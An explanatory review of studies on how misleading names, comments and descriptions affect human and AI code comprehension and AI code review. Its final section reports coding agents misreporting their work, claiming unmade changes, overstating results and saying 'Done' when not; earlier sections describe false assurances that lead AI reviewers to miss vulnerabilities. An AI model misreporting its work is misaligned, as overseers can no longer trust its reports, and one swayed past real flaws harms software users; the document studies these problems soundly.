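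*Descriptive Compound Identifier Names Improve Source Code Comprehension* (Schankin, Berger and colleagues, 2018) compared short identifier names with longer, more descriptive ones. The 88 Java developers in the analysis found semantic errors about 14% faster, or about 30 seconds sooner, with the descriptive names. This difference was barely statistically significant. Names made no detectable difference when the developers looked for a missing bracket or semicolon, which they could find without understanding the program.

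One of the programs shows why names can help with this task. A function called `convertUnderScoreToCamelCase` should capitalise each new word, but it calls `lowercaseFirstLetter`. A reader can see both the programmer's intention and the mistake from the two names. A reader who ignored the names would know what the function does but might not notice that it is wrong.

### Real names that misled professionals

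In *Effects of Variable Names on Comprehension* (2017), Avidan and Feitelson tested nine professional developers on six methods (functions that belong to a class) from widely used Java libraries. They hid the method names and asked what each method did. Some developers saw the original variable names, while others first saw the letters `a`, `b`, `c` and so on in their place, and got the real names back in two stages.

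The original names clearly helped with three of the methods. Developers who had these names from the start took 2.5 to 8 minutes to understand a method that reverses part of an array, compared with 7 to 19 minutes for those who started with letters in place of the names.

The result was different for `replaceChars`, whose parameters are `str`, `searchChars` and `replaceChars`. The function replaces individual characters. If the text is "banana", the search characters are "an" and the replacements are "xy", every *a* becomes *x* and every *n* becomes *y*, giving "bxyxyx". Replacing the string "an" with "xy" would give "bxyxya" instead. Three of the four developers who had the original names said early on that the parameters made the purpose clear and that the function did a simple string replacement. One of them changed his mind after reading further, but the other two kept the wrong answer.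 Everyone who started with letters got it right.

Another method shortens a text by replacing its middle. One of its variables is called `targetSting` (a misspelling of "string") but holds a number. One developer who saw the original names gave up after 21 minutes, and another answered wrongly. Everyone who first saw letters in place of the names answered correctly.

The groups were tiny, and the second group eventually saw the real names too, so this was not a clean test of real names against none. Studying the code first may have protected that group. But the two wrong answers about `replaceChars` were the same and matched what the names suggested, which is the pattern a directional test is meant to detect. The names were also real, and *Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension* (2021) points out that the original developers presumably didn't mean to mislead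 anyone.

### Fifty students and twenty functions

Comparing people with models requires giving both the same questions. *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) gave 50 computer science undergraduates output-prediction questions about ten Python and ten JavaScript functions, each under 15 lines long. Each student answered 12 questions in 75 minutes, with pencil and paper but no way to run the code, and never saw the same function twice.

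Each function had five versions. One kept the original variable names, one used uninformative names such as `var_bc5a`, and one used misleading names. A fourth kept the original names but altered the control flow, for example by splitting the program into numbered steps inside a loop that selects the next step. The fifth combined altered control flow with uninformative names.

The misleading names came from other people's code. A function that adds up earlier terms of a number sequence became `smoothArea`, and its input `n` became `_lastNSecs`. Names like these suggest the wrong subject but no particular wrong output, so it isn't possible to test whether wrong answers match what the names suggest.

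The function names make the comparison harder to interpret. In every version except the misleading one, the function was called `myFunct`. The "original" version therefore lacked what may be its most informative name. The misleading version also differed from the neutral one in having a meaningful function name at all.

The students answered 40.5% of questions correctly with the original names, 38.7% with neutral names and 38.0% with misleading ones. Each figure is based on 106 to 131 answers, so the differences have a margin of error of about 12 points. Misleading names may have had no effect on the students' scores or may have lowered them by 10 points or more.

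The averages also combine opposite results for the two languages. In JavaScript, accuracy fell from 43% with original names to 21% with neutral names and 26% with misleading ones. In Python, it rose from 38% with original names to 53% with neutral names and 50% with misleading ones. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the original Python names encouraged hasty assumptions and that renaming made students read more carefully. That is possible, given what happened with `replaceChars`, but the rise in Python could also be due to chance, though the fall in JavaScript is harder to explain by chance.

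Many of the errors probably had little to do with names. The number-sequence function returns 927 for the input 14, which takes a long series of additions to work out. Only one of the twelve students who saw it with original or misleading names got it right. Most of the wrong answers were small numbers such as 3, 5 or 15, so these students probably guessed instead of finishing the calculation.

Response times give some evidence that people can recover from a false name. Students took 140 seconds on average with the original code and about a minute longer with the altered versions. Right answers tended to be faster than wrong ones in most versions, but slower when the names were misleading. Nguyen and colleagues infer that students who answered quickly trusted the names, while slower students traced the code. If careful students were slower and more accurate in general, the other versions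 should have shown the same pattern.

### The same functions given to models

In *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, Le and colleagues gave these functions to seven open models with at most 8 billion parameters. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Reader | Original names | Neutral names | Misleading names | Altered control flow | Neutral names and altered control flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
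| All students | 40.5 | 38.7 | 38.0 | 34.2 | 31.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.8 | 64.2 | 51.8 | 57.0 | 56.2 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 45.0 | 44.0 | 34.2 | 37.6 | 33.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.6 | 23.4 | 12.4 | 16.8 | 19.8 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 12.4 | 13.2 | 9.6 | 10.8 | 11.4 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 9.4 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 12.4 | 12.2 |
| Phi-4 Mini | 6.0 | 4.2 | 4.4 | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 4.6 |

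The three highest-scoring models lost between 10 and 12 points when names went from neutral to misleading, while the students lost less than 1. Misleading names also hurt the two strongest models more than altered control flow did, whereas the students had more trouble with the control flow.

These contrasts are suggestive, but the students' margin of error includes a loss as large as DeepSeek's. The model scores are also uncertain, because each is based on 500 answers about the same 20 functions.

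Most of DeepSeek's loss came from the ten JavaScript functions. It scored 58% on them with either original or neutral names, and 38% with misleading ones. Its Python score fell from 70% to 65%. The students also had trouble with renamed JavaScript, but neutral names hurt them at least as much as misleading ones. They seem to have struggled without the original names, whereas the misleading names confused DeepSeek.

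The scores are averages over 21 prompts, some of which discouraged the models from reasoning or cut their answers short. When simply asked for the output, DeepSeek got 70% right with original names, 65% with neutral names and 55% with misleading ones. When the prompt asked for line-by-line work and included a worked example, the scores were 65%, 70% and 45%. DeepSeek therefore still did worst with misleading names when given step-by-step instructions, although each of these figures covers only 20 functions.

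Le and colleagues also checked whether models and students found the same versions hard. The correlation between model and student accuracy was 0.30 to 0.47 for the four reasoning models and 0.10 or less for the other three. Phi-4 Mini, which got at most 6% of answers right, had the highest correlation. Such a correlation shows that some code is hard for both, but not that they make the same mistakes, because a model and a student can give different wrong answers for the same function.

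### Did experienced students resist false names?

The most experienced students appeared to do better with less helpful names. Their accuracy was 40.5% with original names, 44.0% with neutral names and 55.6% with misleading ones. Le and colleagues take this as a sign that experts rely less on names and more on structure, and they stress that no model showed the same pattern.

But the "experts" were undergraduates who reported more than a year's experience with the language, 11 for JavaScript and 15 for Python. The percentages fit 17 right answers out of 42, 11 out of 25 and 15 out of 27. If these students had done only as well with misleading names as with the original ones, they would have got about 11 of the 27 right, so the improvement is about four answers.

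Earlier research doesn't settle whether experience helps. In an experiment with 66 students, Hänsch, Schankin and colleagues found that programming experience might not help people understand obfuscated code efficiently (*Programming Experience Might Not Help in Comprehending Obfuscated Source Code Efficiently*). Teasley found in 1994 that nonsense names made it harder for novices to grasp what a program was for but made no difference to experienced programmers. In another study, Schankin and colleagues found a significant benefit from descriptive names only among more experienced developers, and Wiedenbeck found that advanced programmers relied more on beacons. Experience may help people use good names and manage without them, but neither skill guarantees that they will notice a false one.

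### Were the models confidently wrong?

People who trust a false name may feel sure of a wrong answer. Le and colleagues looked for something similar in nine small models, using another 50 problems. No students answered these problems, so this part has no human comparison.

They first measured how far the misleading names had moved from the originals in meaning, which they call semantic displacement. Software turned each name into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a score $D$ combined the distance between the old and new names with how much more suggestive the new name was. The extra displacement from misleading names was

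$$\Delta = D_{\text{original} \to \text{misleading}} - D_{\text{original} \to \text{neutral}}$$

Displacement is an imperfect measure of how misleading a name is. `min` and `max` are closely related words, but swapping them could mislead a reader far more than renaming a number sequence `smoothArea`.

Le and colleagues measured a model's confidence in an answer as the average log-probability of the tokens it generated, compared with its other answers under the same condition. They counted a wrong answer as a high-confidence error if its confidence was at least one standard deviation above the average. They also measured how much of a model's uncertainty about its own text fell on names, which they call identifier spikes.

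| Answers to misleadingly named code | Number of answers | Correct (%) | High-confidence errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low displacement and few spikes | 202 | 31.7 | 5.0 |
| Highest fifth for displacement | 450 | 33.1 | 6.9 |
| Highest fifth for spikes | 450 | 36.0 | 8.4 |
| Highest fifth for both | 80 | 21.3 | 10.0 |

Displacement alone hardly changed accuracy, and answers with many spikes were slightly more accurate than the baseline. Accuracy was clearly lower only when both factors were present. Le and colleagues conclude that misleading names cause high-confidence errors in these cases, but they have little evidence. The 80 answers with both factors included eight errors (10%), about four more than the baseline rate would give. Displacement is also the same for every answer about a given function, so those 80 answers probably come from ten functions at most.

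Misleading names did not generally raise confidence either. When they replaced neutral names, average confidence in wrong answers rose on 24 problems and fell on 26. The confidence measure is also flawed, because a model stuck repeating the same text assigns a high probability to each next token and so appears confident. Le and colleagues suspect that such loops explain the low accuracy of the most confident answers, so some "confident errors" may reflect repetition rather than firm beliefs about the code.

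On misleadingly named code, the students' right answers took longer than their wrong ones, but the models showed no sign of this pattern. The models' right answers averaged 962 tokens and their wrong ones 1,014, a difference that could be due to chance. Token counts and seconds are only loosely comparable, but people may recover from a false name in a way these models did not.

People clearly rely on names too. The developers who misread `replaceChars` made much the same kind of mistake as Gemma made with the parameter names of `randomNum`. It is still unknown whether people make such mistakes less often or correct them more easily. The students were mostly inexperienced, and the comparison included no frontier models. Repeating it with the best models of late 2026 would require harder programs, because even Gemini 3 Pro made too few mistakes on CRUXEval's short functions to compare with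 people's.

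## Do misleading descriptions change the verdicts of AI code reviewers?

Programmers usually propose changes to shared software through pull requests, each with a description of what the change does and why. Someone reviews the change before it becomes part of the software. Language models now do some of this reviewing, and the workload is growing quickly. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (2026) cites GitHub figures showing that monthly code changes recorded on the site rose from 1.4 billion to 2.9 billion between April and August 2026.

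Whether a reviewer should call something a defect often depends on what the code is for. Unlike a model that predicts outputs, a reviewer of `total_price` should check the code against its docstring and object that it doesn't return a sum. *Sphinx* (2026), a framework for training and testing AI reviewers, treats the intent stated in a pull request as necessary for a good review. Programmers quoted in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) complain that AI-written code often comes without a rationale, so they have to reconstruct its purpose before they can judge it. Deleting all the wording to prevent misleading descriptions therefore does more harm in review than in output prediction.

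Descriptions can also contain assurances that the code is safe. A reviewer needs to judge code against its stated purpose but should check any assurances, which isn't always possible. For example, `largest_price` stops with an error if the list is empty, and a programmer might write in a comment that the list is never empty. That could be true because another file checks the list first, but a reviewer can't tell from the function alone. The false comments in CodeCrash were easier to reject because the code given to the model was enough to refute them.

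Most experiments on this question use security vulnerabilities. A missing security check is usually a defect regardless of what the programmer intended, and the published fix shows where the defect was.

### False assurances in comments

In February 2026, Thornton tested whether false assurances in comments make models miss flaws in code. The test used 100 programs written for the purpose (50 in Python, 30 in JavaScript and 20 in Java). Each had one vulnerability and was typically 15 to 60 lines long.

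The programs came in up to eight versions that differed only in their comments. One version had no comments. Four others had accurate comments that warned of the flaw, neutral comments, comments that misdescribed the code, or false assurances of safety. The remaining three had more elaborate false assurances and covered only the first 30 programs. The study tested five commercial models on all eight versions, and three open models on only the version without comments and the one with the simpler false assurances. There were 9,366 trials in total. An answer counted as a detection if it contained a keyword for that program's flaw.

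| Model | Detected, no comments (%) | Detected, false assurances (%) | Flaws newly missed | Flaws newly detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.0 | 94.0 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 93.0 | 91.9 | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.9 | 91.9 | 4 | 4 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 89.0 | 93.0 | 1 | 5 |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 96.1 | 92.0 | 5 | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.0 | 71.0 | 12 | 11 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 70.0 | 72.0 | 10 | 12 |
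| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 53.0 | 58.0 | 12 | 17 |

None of the differences came close to statistical significance. For a single model, that is weak evidence of no effect. If false assurances made a model miss an extra 5 flaws in 100 and never helped it, a test of this size would find a significant loss (p < 0.05) less than 40% of the time. With a more lenient threshold (p < 0.10), the chance is about 56%, not the roughly 80% that Thornton gives.

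The combined counts are more convincing. Across the eight models, 48 flaws went from detected to missed and 53 went from missed to detected. A general loss in detection of more than about two points would be unlikely to produce those counts, although the models all saw the same programs, so their results aren't fully independent.

When accurate comments explicitly warned of the flaw, the commercial models still detected only 92% to 96% of flaws, compared with 89% to 96% without any comments. A model that relied on the comments should have found nearly every flaw, though the keyword scoring may have missed a few correct answers. Comments that misdescribed the code lowered all five commercial models' scores, but only by 1 to 4 points. These models therefore seem to have given comments little weight, whether accurate or misleading.

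The commercial models newly missed 14 flaws and newly caught 13. Thornton attributes the 14 misses to the comments, but they may be partly due to chance, because each model reviewed each version only once per prompt and repeated reviews often differ. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), a second review of the same correct programs turned 28 of 167 rejections into acceptances.

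Some of the 14 newly missed flaws may still be real effects. Three models missed the flaw in the same Java program, which has a complicated authorisation check, only when the program came with false assurances. When the prompt included an instruction to distrust comments, the number of newly missed flaws fell from 14 to 4.

### Does deleting the comments help?

Thornton advises against deleting comments before a review, arguing that this hurts weaker models, but the evidence is thin. DeepSeek Chat's detection rate fell from 93% to 89% when software removed the comments, but it also scored 89% on the uncommented programs in the main test, and the difference between 93% and 89% was not significant. Sonar Pro lost one point, while Claude Opus 4.6 gained about 3 points and GPT-5.2 gained 4.

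The comments removed in this test were misleading, so the results don't show whether weaker models benefit from honest comments. The gains are also uncertain. Each model had about 290 trials per defence, so the averages apparently include the extra conditions that covered only the first 30 programs, which were easier than the rest.

The best defence was to give the models the findings of conventional code-analysis tools, which raised detection to 96.9%. Thornton had already confirmed that such tools could find every flaw in the set, so their findings probably pointed the models to the flaws.

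Thornton did not measure false alarms, in which a reviewer flags sound code, so a model that listed every flaw it could think of would have scored close to 100%. AI reviewers of hardware designs behaved somewhat like this in *RTLReviewBench* (2026), where they rarely missed bugs but routinely rejected correct designs. False alarms make up a larger share of rejections when most code is sound. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* estimates that if one program in ten were faulty, about 35% of rejections under its most detailed prompt would be of correct code. A prompt that asked only for a verdict caused fewer false alarms.

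### Telling the model that there are no bugs

A month after Thornton's paper, *Measuring and Exploiting Confirmation Bias in LLM-Assisted Security Code Review* (Mitropoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) reported a much larger effect. The researchers took 250 pairs of vulnerable and repaired files from open-source projects and dropped three vulnerable files whose contents were missing. The median file had 707 lines, and more than half of the repairs changed five lines or fewer, so telling the two versions apart can mean noticing a single missing check.

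Four models judged every file under five prompts. One prompt was neutral, two suggested that the code had a flaw (one weakly, one strongly), and two suggested that it had none (also one weakly, one strongly). The suggestions were in the request itself, not in code comments or a change description.

The next table compares the neutral prompt with the one that strongly suggested there was no flaw. The last two columns come from a manual check of whether the model had identified the real vulnerability. All figures are percentages.

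| Model | Repaired files flagged, neutral | Vulnerable files flagged, neutral | Vulnerable files flagged, told no flaw | Real flaw identified, neutral | Real flaw identified, told no flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 96.8 | 97.2 | 3.6 | 31.2 | 3.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.4 | 68.4 | 8.5 | 19.8 | 5.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.8 | 95.5 | 79.4 | 40.5 | 36.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 95.2 | 96.8 | 53.8 | 32.8 | 29.1 |

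The suggestion reduced detection by between 16.2 percentage points (Gemini 2.0 Flash) and 93.5 percentage points (GPT-4o-mini), which the paper's abstract reports as 16% to 93%. As a share of the original detections, the reductions range from 17% to 96%.

With the neutral prompt, the models flagged repaired files almost as often as vulnerable ones, so their verdicts barely indicated whether a file was vulnerable. Claude 3.5 Haiku flagged 68.4% of both. GPT-4o-mini had been flagging nearly every file, so it lost few useful verdicts when it stopped.

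The manual check is a better measure of how much the suggestion reduced detection of real flaws. GPT-4o-mini's detection rate fell by 28 percentage points and Claude 3.5 Haiku's by about 15, both serious drops. The rates for Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3 each fell by less than 4 points. The paper marks these two small drops as highly significant, but the test it names gives a p-value of about 0.4 for each.

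The abstract also reports that false-alarm rates changed little. This refers to tests of the opposite suggestion, that repaired code contained a flaw. Three of the models already flagged more than 90% of repaired files, so their rates could rise only slightly. Claude 3.5 Haiku's rate started lower and rose by 13.6 points under the strong suggestion. It fell by 25 points under the weak one, so the model's verdicts depended on the wording in ways that a simple bias toward the suggested answer can't explain. The results table doesn't include false-alarm rates for the suggestion that the code was sound. Those rates would show whether that suggestion made the models worse at telling good code from bad or just less likely to flag either.

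Mitropoulos and colleagues conclude that the effect was stronger for injection flaws, which let an attacker's input run as commands or code, than for errors in handling memory. Their evidence is a rise in what they call the true positive rate, but the overall rate they report under that name fell. The figures that rose appear to be the share of flagged files in which the model identified the real flaw. By another count, the effect appears stronger for memory errors. When told there was no flaw, all four models missed the flaw in 23 of the 99 files with memory errors (23%) but in only 11 of the 148 with injection flaws (7%). In the files that all four missed, the missing protection was typically a subtle check that could plausibly be called unnecessary.

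### What ignoring the description restored

Mitropoulos and colleagues found that false change descriptions could also lead commercial review tools to approve changes that reintroduced known flaws. Telling GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, to ignore the description restored detection in all 12 affected cases. For Claude Code, a coding agent that reviewed changes on its own, removing the description restored detection in 11 of 16 cases, and adding the same instruction raised the total to 15.

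These recoveries are good evidence that the descriptions contributed to the misses, but they probably overstate how well the remedy works. The researchers retested only cases that the tools had got wrong, and the tools might have got some of these right on any second attempt. Every change also reintroduced a flaw, so a tool that had merely become stricter would seem to have improved. Some reviews still referred to the descriptions after the tools were told to ignore them, much as some models in CodeCrash couldn't ignore false comments when told to.

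### More warnings without better judgement

Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) measured both detections and false alarms in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*. They gave eight models 435 vulnerable C and C++ functions and 435 sound counterparts. They kept the code the same and varied what the prompt said about the code author's reputation, the aim of the review or the result of an earlier check. Each kind of text had a reassuring and an alarming version.

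The table shows how many percentage points more often four of the models flagged code when it came with the alarming version. The first number in each cell is for vulnerable functions and the second is for sound ones.

| Model | Author's reputation | Aim of the review | Earlier check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −4.4 / −5.8 | +21.5 / +21.7 | −9.3 / −10.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.7 / −1.6 | +13.6 / +18.7 | +28.1 / +32.4 |
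| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +3.8 / +3.4 | +19.9 / +20.6 | +4.3 / +5.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +17.6 / +18.4 | +35.0 / +36.8 | +40.9 / +44.6 |

The two numbers in each cell are close together, and this held across all the models. On average, false alarms rose by 0.994 percentage points for each one-point rise in detections. Half of the functions in the set were vulnerable, and so were between 49% and 55% of the functions the models flagged. The wording changed how often the models flagged code but hardly affected how well they separated vulnerable functions from sound ones.

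Even when a verdict changed from wrong to right, the reviewer's explanation could still be wrong. In nine cases, GPT-5.2 called a vulnerable function safe with the neutral prompt but flagged it when the prompt praised the author's expertise. It identified the actual flaw in two of the nine, was partly right in two and was wrong in five. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* describes a similar case, in which the reviewer blocked a vulnerable change over a different supposed problem and never mentioned the missing ownership check.

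Some of this may be rational. If a model can barely tell good code from bad, the author's record or an earlier check is useful evidence, just as a function's name is useful to a reader who often misreads code. Shahriar and colleagues reply that a model using such evidence sensibly would inspect the code more closely, which shouldn't produce more false alarms. But a reviewer who can't tell by inspecting the code would reasonably flag more code, both good and bad, after seeing an unfavourable record or check. This defence fails for the aim of the review, though, because the aim isn't evidence about the particular code. The aim had the largest average effect, and it moved all eight models in the expected direction.

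The models had to keep their explanations to ten words, which left them little room to work through the code in their answers. The effects might be smaller without that limit.

### Why Thornton found so little

The age and strength of the models can't fully explain why Thornton's results differ from those of Mitropoulos and colleagues. Thornton's commercial models were mostly newer and stronger than the four that Mitropoulos and colleagues tested, but Thornton's three open models date from 2024, and false assurances didn't lower their overall scores either. Thornton's comments hardly affected GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, yet changing the aim of the review shifted their detection rates by about 20 points in the experiment by Shahriar and colleagues. None of these models is among the strongest of late 2026.

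Differences in scoring explain part of the contrast. Thornton counted an answer only if it contained a keyword for the particular flaw, whereas Mitropoulos and colleagues counted any "yes" in their headline figures. On their stricter measure, the losses for Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3 are about as small as the changes Thornton found. The results for GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku need another explanation. The answer format may have contributed, because it put the yes-or-no verdict before the explanation, and a model that has already answered "no" is unlikely to then name a flaw.

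The two experiments also put the false statement in different places. Thornton's prompts asked for flaws, and only the comments said there were none. In the other experiment, the person asking for the review seemed to have already decided whether the code had flaws. A model could go along with that person without trusting descriptions of code in general, as some models may have done with CodeCrash's false hints. Neither experiment tested the same statement in both places, so their data can't separate the effect of its position from the effect of its content.

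Shahriar and colleagues included a favourable earlier check in the prompt, which resembles the false assurances Thornton put in comments. It changed GPT-5.2's detection rate by only 0.25 points, so moving an assurance from a comment to the prompt apparently isn't enough to sway this model, although changing the aim of the review is. Claude Sonnet 4.6's detection rate fell by about 12 points after a favourable check. It is unclear why this differs from Thornton's result, because Thornton tested a different Claude model on easier code.

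Misleading text attached to code can change a reviewer's verdict. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) tested models that grade whether programs are correct, in five programming languages. Superficial changes, including claims of authority, swayed every model tested, and larger models weren't reliably more resistant. *ALIBI* (Wu and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) found that false comments can change the verdicts of vulnerability detectors built for research. Thornton's null result therefore applies only to the comments and reviewers in that test. *SEVRA-BENCH* (Melo, Fogliato and colleagues, 2026) found that newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, vary greatly in how susceptible they are to false descriptions of code changes.

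How hard a flaw is to detect probably matters as well. Shahriar and colleagues compared flaws that require following a program's state with flaws that have a recognisable pattern. The code author's reputation shifted detection by an average of 17.0 points for the state-dependent flaws and 8.6 for the pattern-based ones, and the result of an earlier check shifted it by 16.8 and 10.5. But one of the two ways of changing the review's aim had almost the same effect on both (25.7 and 24.8 points). Weak cues may matter mainly when a model is unsure, while strong ones can also suppress warnings about obvious flaws. Shahriar and colleagues also cite work from the security conference NDSS 2026 in which models overlooked subtle bugs in code that looked familiar.

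Thornton's own data partly conflict with the idea that uncertainty makes a model easy to mislead. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 found only 53% of the flaws in uncommented code, so it must often have been unsure, yet it found slightly more when comments gave false assurances. It may have missed flaws because it lacked the knowledge to recognize them, a problem that no comment could make worse.

Ordinary review is much harder than Thornton's test. *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) tested eight frontier models on 350 real pull requests. When the models saw only the changed lines, they found 15% to 31% of the issues that human reviewers had raised, whereas Thornton's commercial models found about 90% of the planted flaws. The scores aren't directly comparable, because the issues human reviewers raised were not all security flaws and reviewers can disagree about what deserves a comment. Still, a reviewer that misses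 most issues in real changes may face many more borderline decisions than it would in Thornton's short programs, and a false assurance would have more chances to change the verdict.

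## How can AI-written code be overseen when its descriptions may be wrong?

A coding agent usually writes the names, comments and change description along with the code. If it misunderstands what its code does, the same mistake can appear in all three. A model reviewing the change then reads the false description next to the code, and a human supervisor may read only the description, so both can be misled even though nobody intended to deceive them.

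Anthropic's model Claude now writes about 90% of the company's code, according to its stock market filing, as reported in LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026). Anthropic sells coding agents, so the share is probably lower at most other companies.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with its agent Claude Code. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do and left most of the decisions about how to do it to Claude. To learn about Claude's decisions, a supervisor has to read either the code or the agent's account of it.

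AI-written descriptions of code changes can be long. *Agent or Human?* (2026) compared commit messages (the notes attached to each recorded change) within the same projects. A typical message from Claude Code had 73 words, compared with 10 for a typical human one.

### How often agents' descriptions are wrong

Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 23,247 pull requests by five coding agents. They gave each description a score from 0 to 1:

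$$s = 0.3\,s_s + 0.4\,s_f + 0.3\,s_t$$

Here $s_s$ measures whether the description's length suits the amount of changed code, $s_f$ whether the kinds of file it mentions really changed, and $s_t$ whether its wording fits the type of task, such as a bug fix. A score below 0.61 counted as a clear mismatch. Of the pull requests, 1.7% were clear mismatches, and the rate ranged from 0.4% for the agent Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot.

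The true rate could be well above 1.7%. In a sample of 600 pull requests that the researchers labelled by hand, the formula detected only 55% of the mismatches. They had also selected the sample partly by score, so it probably contained too few of the high-scoring descriptions that make up most of the full set. Any mismatches among those would lower the 55% further. The formula also doesn't compare claims with behaviour, so a description of code as summing the prices could score well even if the code returned the largest price.

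Gong and colleagues also sorted 432 partly or fully mismatched descriptions by type of problem. The most common, at 45.4%, was claiming changes the agent had not made.

Other work is more favourable. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) found that agents' descriptions generally match their edits, with an average similarity of 0.94 on one measure, compared with 0.93 for people's. According to *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026), agents describe single commits better than people do, but people are better at summarising a whole pull request. Similarity scores are a weak test of accuracy, though, because a description can closely resemble a change and still get one important word wrong.

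Yang, He and colleagues (2026) found a much higher figure in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. They sampled real conversations between developers and agents, and checked one work report from each against the record of what the agent had done. Of 435 reports, 162 (37%) contained at least one false or unsupported claim. Their published detection rates imply that about 484 of 2,356 individual claims, or one in five, were false or unsupported.

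The 37% and the 1.7% are hard to compare. One unsupported claim in a long report counts toward the 37%, even if the claim is true, whereas a pull request counts toward the 1.7% only if its description as a whole fits the change badly. For oversight, counting individual claims is more useful, because one false claim can be enough to get a faulty change accepted.

Yang and colleagues also studied 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user challenged them. The agent had overstated what its work achieved in 69% of these claims, and misstated which actions it had taken in only 4%. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". But it had uploaded the result to the wrong place, so the pull request it was supposed to update hadn't changed.

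These problems may be becoming relatively more common. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found inaccurate self-reports in 22.6% of 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something an agent had done. That share grew over time, although such episodes became rarer overall. The data leave out false claims that no developer noticed, which are the most worrying for oversight.

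### When a description overrides the code

A false description can also change what an agent writes next. Many projects contain an instruction file that tells agents about the project's conventions, and this file can go out of date. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small Python projects in which the file specified one convention and the existing code used another, such as a different way to display messages. They asked two agents to add a feature to each project.

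The agents followed the file in 90.1% of their choices and the code in 4.2%. They ran on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, so even fairly recent models have this problem. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs but still mostly followed the file. OpenAI's Codex CLI rewrote existing code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's own tests then failed in 17 of those 20.

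Xu and Wu attribute this to the way agents receive information. The file reaches the model as an instruction, while the code arrives as tool output. Models learn to give tool output less authority so that text hidden in a file they read can't take control of them. The researchers added a sentence to the user's instructions telling the agent to follow the existing code when the documentation disagreed with it and to report any conflicts. The share of choices that followed the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%. Before the change, Claude Code, at least, had evidently read the code correctly but followed the file anyway.

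The sentence helps only if the file is the outdated source. If a team has just decided on a new convention, the file will be correct and the code old, so the sentence would make agents keep writing the old way. Xu and Wu didn't test this case. The request to report conflicts may be the more widely useful half of the sentence, and both agents reported them in all 160 runs that included it.

There is evidence that agents write false descriptions, that they let outdated ones override the code, and that misleading descriptions change some AI reviewers' verdicts. These errors may build on one another in real projects, but this is an inference, because the experiments studied them separately.

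Less is known about human supervisors. In Gong and colleagues' data, projects accepted 28.3% of the clearly mismatched pull requests and 80.0% of the others, so people may notice many mismatches. But more than half of the mismatched ones came from Copilot, and projects accepted only 3.4% of those. Excluding Copilot, projects accepted about 62% of the mismatched pull requests and 82% of the others. Some of the mismatched pull requests were probably unfinished, since the researchers advise reviewers to look for empty changes and phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". These signs are much easier to spot than a false claim about what the code does.

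### Asking a model for specific contradictions

Simply asking a model whether a description matches the code is a poor safeguard. *DocPrism* (Xu, Wahab and colleagues, 2026) tried this with Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from 2024, which flagged more than 90% of documented functions as mismatched. It often did so because the documentation left out details of the code, which is normal because documentation is meant to be shorter than the code.

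Their tool, DocPrism, uses the same model but breaks the question into smaller ones:

1. The model summarises the documentation and then the code.
2. It answers yes or no to whether the documentation promises something the code doesn't do. If yes, it quotes the passage and explains.
3. It does the same for direct contradictions between the two.
4. It does the same for code that the documentation doesn't mention.
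5. An ordinary program deletes the answers to step 4 and shows the rest to a developer.

For `total_price`, step 3 should report that the docstring describes a sum while the loop keeps the largest item. Step 4 gives the model a separate place to report missing detail. On a set of 52 Python functions, the model still flagged 98% when the prompt simply told it not to report missing detail, while DocPrism flagged 14%.

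The main test covered 1,991 functions from 20 popular open-source projects. DocPrism flagged 337 of them (17%), and the researchers confirmed a real mismatch in 211 of those, a precision of 63%. The documentation was therefore wrong for at least 11% of the functions tested, and the true share may be higher because nobody checked the functions that DocPrism didn't flag. Some mismatches were minor, such as a wrong parameter type, but almost half concerned what the function does.

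DocPrism's recall, the share of real mismatches that it finds, is much less certain. The researchers measured it on the 52 Python functions, which they had labelled in advance. The paper gives a recall of 0.71, but the accuracy and F1 score it reports are consistent with DocPrism finding five of six mismatches, a recall of 0.83. Either way, six mismatches are too few for a reliable estimate.

The main burden of using DocPrism is the time people spend checking its alarms. The tool needs about 22 seconds per function on a powerful graphics processor, but a person needed 5 to 15 minutes to check each alarm, or roughly 28 to 84 hours for all 337. About a third of the false alarms arose because the function under review called another function whose behavior the model couldn't see.

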